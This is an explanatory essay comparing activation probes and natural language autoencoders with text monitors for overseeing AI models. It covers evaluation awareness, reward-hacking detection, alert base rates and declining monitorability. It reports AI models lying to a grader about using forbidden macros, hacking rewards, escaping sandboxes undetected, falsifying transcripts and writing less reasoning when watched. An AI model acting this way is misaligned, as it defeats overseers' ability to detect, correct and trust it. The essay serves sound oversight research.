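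An activation monitor can also be worth having because it needs little compute. A linear probe adds almost nothing to the computation the model has already done, whereas a language-model monitor must process the whole transcript. But some text monitors need little compute too. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared language-model monitors with probes and with classifiers that count words, giving rarer words more weight. On six of nine tasks, the best probe or word-counting classifier beat the best language-model monitor. The probes and word-counting classifiers were both trained on examples of the task, and the word-counting classifiers saw only text. So when a trained probe beats a language model, the reason may be its training rather than its access to activations.

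Activations can suggest why a model broke an instruction even when the text already shows that it did. In one transcript from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' study of natural language autoencoders (NLAs), Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut, in a training task. The model used one anyway and added a variable to its script stating that it had not. According to the NLA's descriptions of its activations, the model was reasoning about a grader and meant the variable to mislead it. A text monitor could have caught both the macro and the false statement by comparing the script with the instructions. The descriptions added a possible motive, which would help investigators decide whether the model had made a mistake or tried to deceive.

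### Suspecting a test without saying so

Developers test a model's safety by putting it in invented situations where it could do harm. If the model recognises the situation as a test, it may behave better than it would in real use. Developers can check the model's written reasoning for signs of this evaluation awareness, but a model could recognise a test without writing about it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for unverbalized evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. From each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens in the model's responses, excluding tool calls, and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. A language model then graded the descriptions, and a transcript counted as showing awareness if any of its 50 descriptions referred to a test or benchmark. Two of the researchers also graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 percent. A separate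 grader checked whether the model expressed awareness in its own words.

Among 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities, the NLA measure exceeded 5 percent on ten. On seven of those ten, the model never stated any suspicion. Stated awareness exceeded 5 percent on only one evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports an NLA measure of 16 percent on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, and 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems. The measure was under 1 percent on ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

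The researchers also checked 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool, Claude Code. The measure flagged two, or 4 percent, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers took this as a rough noise floor. With only 50 transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.5 and 14 percent, so rates barely above 5 percent on evaluations are weak evidence of awareness. The 26 percent rate on SWE-bench is much harder to explain as noise.

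#### Three ways of changing what the model suspects

Nobody can observe directly whether a model takes a situation for a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed the conditions in three ways that should make the model more or less suspicious, and checked whether the measure followed:

| What changed | Result | Would the prompt alone reveal the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations compared with real use | Higher on many evaluations | Yes |
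| Steering towards or away from the idea of being tested | Higher or lower, as expected, on all six evaluations | No |
| Rewriting test prompts to be more realistic | The same or lower on all 11 evaluations, though several differences were within noise | Yes |

Claude rewrote the users' messages to create the realistic versions. One multiple-choice chemistry problem became a casual message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The measure should fall after such a change, but someone reading only the two prompts would also find the second less like a test. Comparing evaluations with real use has the same weakness.

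Steering is more informative because it leaves the prompt unchanged. The researchers subtracted the activations for a matched control prompt from those for a prompt stating that the model was being tested, then added or subtracted the resulting vector at every layer. The measure moved as expected even on GPQA, a set of hard science questions on which the model never mentioned a test. Adding the vector mainly shows that the NLA can detect it. Subtracting it is more informative because the descriptions then mentioned tests less often, which would not have happened if the verbalizer mentioned tests regardless of the activations.

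Some of the descriptions counted as aware may not show that the model suspected it was being tested. One described the text as consistent with the format of SWE-bench tasks, and another mentioned a "GPQA-style question". The activations might preserve only the problem's wording and format, and the verbalizer, itself a copy of Claude, might recognise the benchmark from those. Any text monitor familiar with SWE-bench could do the same from the prompt.

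The obvious alternative to the NLA is to ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that its answers might also track its suspicion, but give two reasons to prefer the NLA. A model that sees the whole transcript could connect clues it had not connected while working, and a deceptive model might not answer honestly. They speculate that an NLA is less able to make such extra inferences because it receives one activation at a time.

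### Why the rates are not calibrated

A rate of 26 percent on SWE-bench does not mean that the model believed it was being tested 26 percent of the time, or that it was 26 percent sure. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule that one description in 50 is enough arbitrary, and the choice of 50 has a large effect. If each description independently had a 0.5 percent chance of mentioning a test, the share of transcripts counted as aware would be

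1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 22 percent

With 100 descriptions per transcript, the same chance per description would give a rate of 39 percent per transcript, even though the model had not changed. NLAs also sometimes invent details, so a small rate of false mentions per description could add up to a sizeable rate per transcript.

The measure can also err in the other direction. In the blackmail test, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. This was the only evaluation where awareness expressed in words exceeded 5 percent, and it was higher than the NLA measure. The researchers attribute this to the model mentioning its suspicion in only a small part of a response that runs to thousands of tokens. If the remark took up 20 tokens of a 5,000-token response, 50 randomly chosen tokens would include any of it only about 18 percent of the time.

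Sampling does not fully explain this result, because even the tokens next to the written remark had descriptions that mentioned no suspicion. Reading the model's own words worked better on this test. In other blackmail transcripts, the written reasoning never mentioned that the scenario might be a test, while an NLA description included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The two methods can therefore find different cases, so a developer would want to use both.

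The rates are most useful for comparisons under the same sampling rule. If a new version of a test lowers the rate from 26 to 10 percent, the new version probably looks more realistic to the model. A developer cannot work out from a single rate how many of the model's good results to distrust.

### Probes for reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting credit for a task through a shortcut its designers did not intend, such as copying the answer key or exploiting a bug in the grading. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes that detect it. Goodfire studied three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common tests of AI agents and found reward hacking in 50 to 96 percent of runs, depending on the model and the test.

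To find a signal of hacking, the researchers computed a direction from the difference between average activations on simple, artificial code examples, as in the steering experiments. They then looked for the passages of internet text that activated this direction most strongly. One was about manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests instead of in ordinary use. Another was about a system that was supposed to turn aerial photographs into maps but hid information in the images to use later. Neither passage resembles the coding examples, so the direction seems to represent the general idea of gaming a measure.

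The same evidence raises the question of whether a text monitor could do as well as a probe. A direction that responds to passages about cheating will probably also respond when an agent writes about cheating, and a text monitor can read that writing directly. Goodfire's examples of hacking include models reasoning about hidden tests and models copying a solution from memory after being told to solve the problem themselves. The copying is a better case for a probe, because a remembered solution and a newly worked-out one can be the same text, and the difference might show only in how the model produced it.

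Goodfire compared the probes with language models that monitor written reasoning, and reports that the probes caught hacks these monitors missed and worked well beyond their training data. For a company deciding whether to install a probe, the important figures are how many hacks only the probe catches, how many only the text monitor catches, and how many honest runs the probe flags.

Ivanova and colleagues scored their monitors by the squared geometric mean, which multiplies the share of hacking runs flagged by the share of other runs left alone. A monitor that flags every run scores zero on this measure because it leaves none of the other runs alone. Accuracy would be a poor guide here because hacking was so common. Where 96 percent of runs involve hacking, the same monitor would be 96 percent accurate.

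Not everyone finds probes useful for this purpose. A post on the forum LessWrong is titled *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, where "verifiable" means that a check can confirm the hack. For instance, a program that can confirm that an agent edited its own tests is already a good monitor. A probe can add more where no such check exists, but its accuracy is also harder to establish there.

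#### Warning early, and after more training

An activation monitor may also detect an unsafe answer sooner. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) trained probes on the activations of reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The probes predicted whether the final answer would be unsafe, and performed well even when they had only the early parts of the reasoning. This would let an operator stop a harmful answer before the model wrote it. The advantage comes from the activations only if a text monitor does worse when it reads the same unfinished reasoning.

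Developers also keep training their models, and a probe fitted to one version may not work well on the next. Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, built a monitor on an early version of a coding model, using no model-written examples of hacking. The monitor summarises how the hidden states change over the course of a reply. Further reinforcement learning made the model hack more, but the unchanged monitor still detected the hacking and located it within the reply. The model's representation of hacking had apparently stayed similar enough for the monitor to keep working.

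This stability may not last if developers train a model to avoid a monitor's alerts. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalising whatever a monitor detects can teach a model to misbehave in ways the monitor cannot detect.

### One bad transcript in a thousand

Reward hacking was present in at least half of Goodfire's runs, but the behaviour that worries developers most should be rare in everyday use. Rarity makes even a good monitor hard to act on. Suppose a company checks a million transcripts, of which one in a thousand is bad. Its monitor catches 90 percent of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others:

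| | Transcripts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 1,000 | 900 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,890 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 alerts are genuine, or about 8 percent, so reviewers would go through roughly 12 alerts for each bad transcript they found. The general formula is

share of alerts that are genuine = b × h / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of transcripts that are bad, h the share of bad ones caught and f the share of harmless ones flagged. If half of the transcripts were bad, the same monitor's alerts would be genuine 99 percent of the time. A probe that looks nearly perfect on a test full of hacking could therefore be wrong in 11 out of 12 alerts once it monitors everyday traffic.

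Catching more of the bad transcripts would hardly help. If the monitor caught all 1,000 but still flagged 1 percent of the harmless ones, the share of flagged transcripts that are bad would rise from 8 to 9 percent. If it caught no more bad transcripts than it does now but flagged only 0.1 percent of the harmless ones, that share would rise to 47 percent. AUC doesn't directly measure this, because it averages over all possible cut-offs, while a company that monitors a million transcripts can use only cut-offs with very few false alarms.

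*Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* sets the cut-off for its probes, which were trained on a Llama model, so that they flag at most 1 percent of ordinary chats. It then measures how many deceptive replies the probes catch in situations such as one involving insider trading. This is a better guide to everyday use than AUC, although at the 1 percent limit a million ordinary chats would still produce 10,000 false alarms.

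Monitors that read text also raise many false alarms. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports on a study in which language models read the logs of AI agents. The models caught about 98 percent of reward hacking, but three in five of their alerts were false.

A company can reduce the number of alerts by using two monitors in sequence. A probe that needs little compute could check every transcript, and a slower monitor could check only the 10,890 that the probe flagged. If the second monitor had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the probe's, it would confirm 810 of the 900 bad transcripts and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. About 89 percent of the final alerts would then be genuine, but the company would miss another 90 bad transcripts. If both monitors reacted to the same alarming words, the second would confirm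 the first one's mistakes, and the benefit would shrink or disappear. An activation monitor is therefore most useful alongside a text monitor when the two make different mistakes.

Running monitors in sequence also makes it practical to use methods that need a lot of compute. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Describing 50 activations in each of a million transcripts would take 25 billion tokens, but describing 50 in each of the 10,890 flagged transcripts would take about 270 million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, so the NLA would still describe only a sample of the tokens in the longest flagged transcripts.

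### Reasoning that models no longer write out

Text monitors have worked well partly because models wrote out much of their reasoning. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues warned in *Loss of Oversight* that the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode unless someone intervened. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tracked the properties that monitors rely on. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

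AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports results from tests of models before their release, and a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. The intermediate results must exist somewhere in the activations, but a monitor that reads only text gets only the answer.

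Recent models were also better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still had difficulty doing this over tens of thousands of words. Because the tests used explicit instructions, they show that models can omit content but not how often they do so in everyday use.

In another experiment, AISI asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can reach. The monitor had access to the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off the monitor in 45 percent of the runs where it tried, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI tested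 a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off.

Some models also behave differently when they have information about a monitor. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning after being told that a monitor was watching. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, cites the decline of written reasoning as a reason for Anthropic to monitor activations directly. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less monitorable than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This strengthens the case for activation monitors, since more of the information a model derives may now be missing from its text. But AISI's figures here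 don't measure whether an activation monitor would find that information. A 40-minute solution that a model compresses into its activations may also be hard to read with a probe.

Written reasoning is still useful for monitoring where it exists. In July 2026, OpenAI agents running a cybersecurity test escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report that its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That monitor was not running at the time.

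The investigation that followed also relied on text. Staff from the independent evaluator METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had looked for ways to falsify these records, and METR found small successful changes in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. Henry points out that METR's 91-page report never mentions activations. The investigators could no longer query the main model, so they could not compute its activations afterwards. A developer who wants such evidence has to save activations during the run, or keep the model and the exact inputs needed to recompute them.

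### Activation monitors in use

The first activation monitors that companies put into service dealt with users who try to misuse a model. *AI safety at the frontier*, a review of research from January 2026, describes probes from Anthropic and Google DeepMind:

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| What the probe reads | Activations from all layers | Activations from one middle layer |
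| What it classifies | The user's request and the model's reply | The user's request only |
| Main danger | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks |

The review describes such probes as a practical part of safety systems because they offer strong protection for the resources they use. However, in Google DeepMind's tests, known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, still succeeded more than 1 percent of the time against every method.

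Evidence of misuse is often already in the request, so these probes can succeed by reading information about the input, which takes little compute. Detecting a model's own hidden aims is harder because it depends on derived information that the text may not contain. According to the review, neither system dealt with misalignment, including the possibility that reinforcement learning could train a model to evade its probe.

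Anthropic's researchers have since turned to monitoring the model itself. In May 2026, the company said NLAs were too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training. In December, Lindsey listed monitoring for unverbalized misalignment among the interpretability team's main research directions, and said it was increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy activation monitors.
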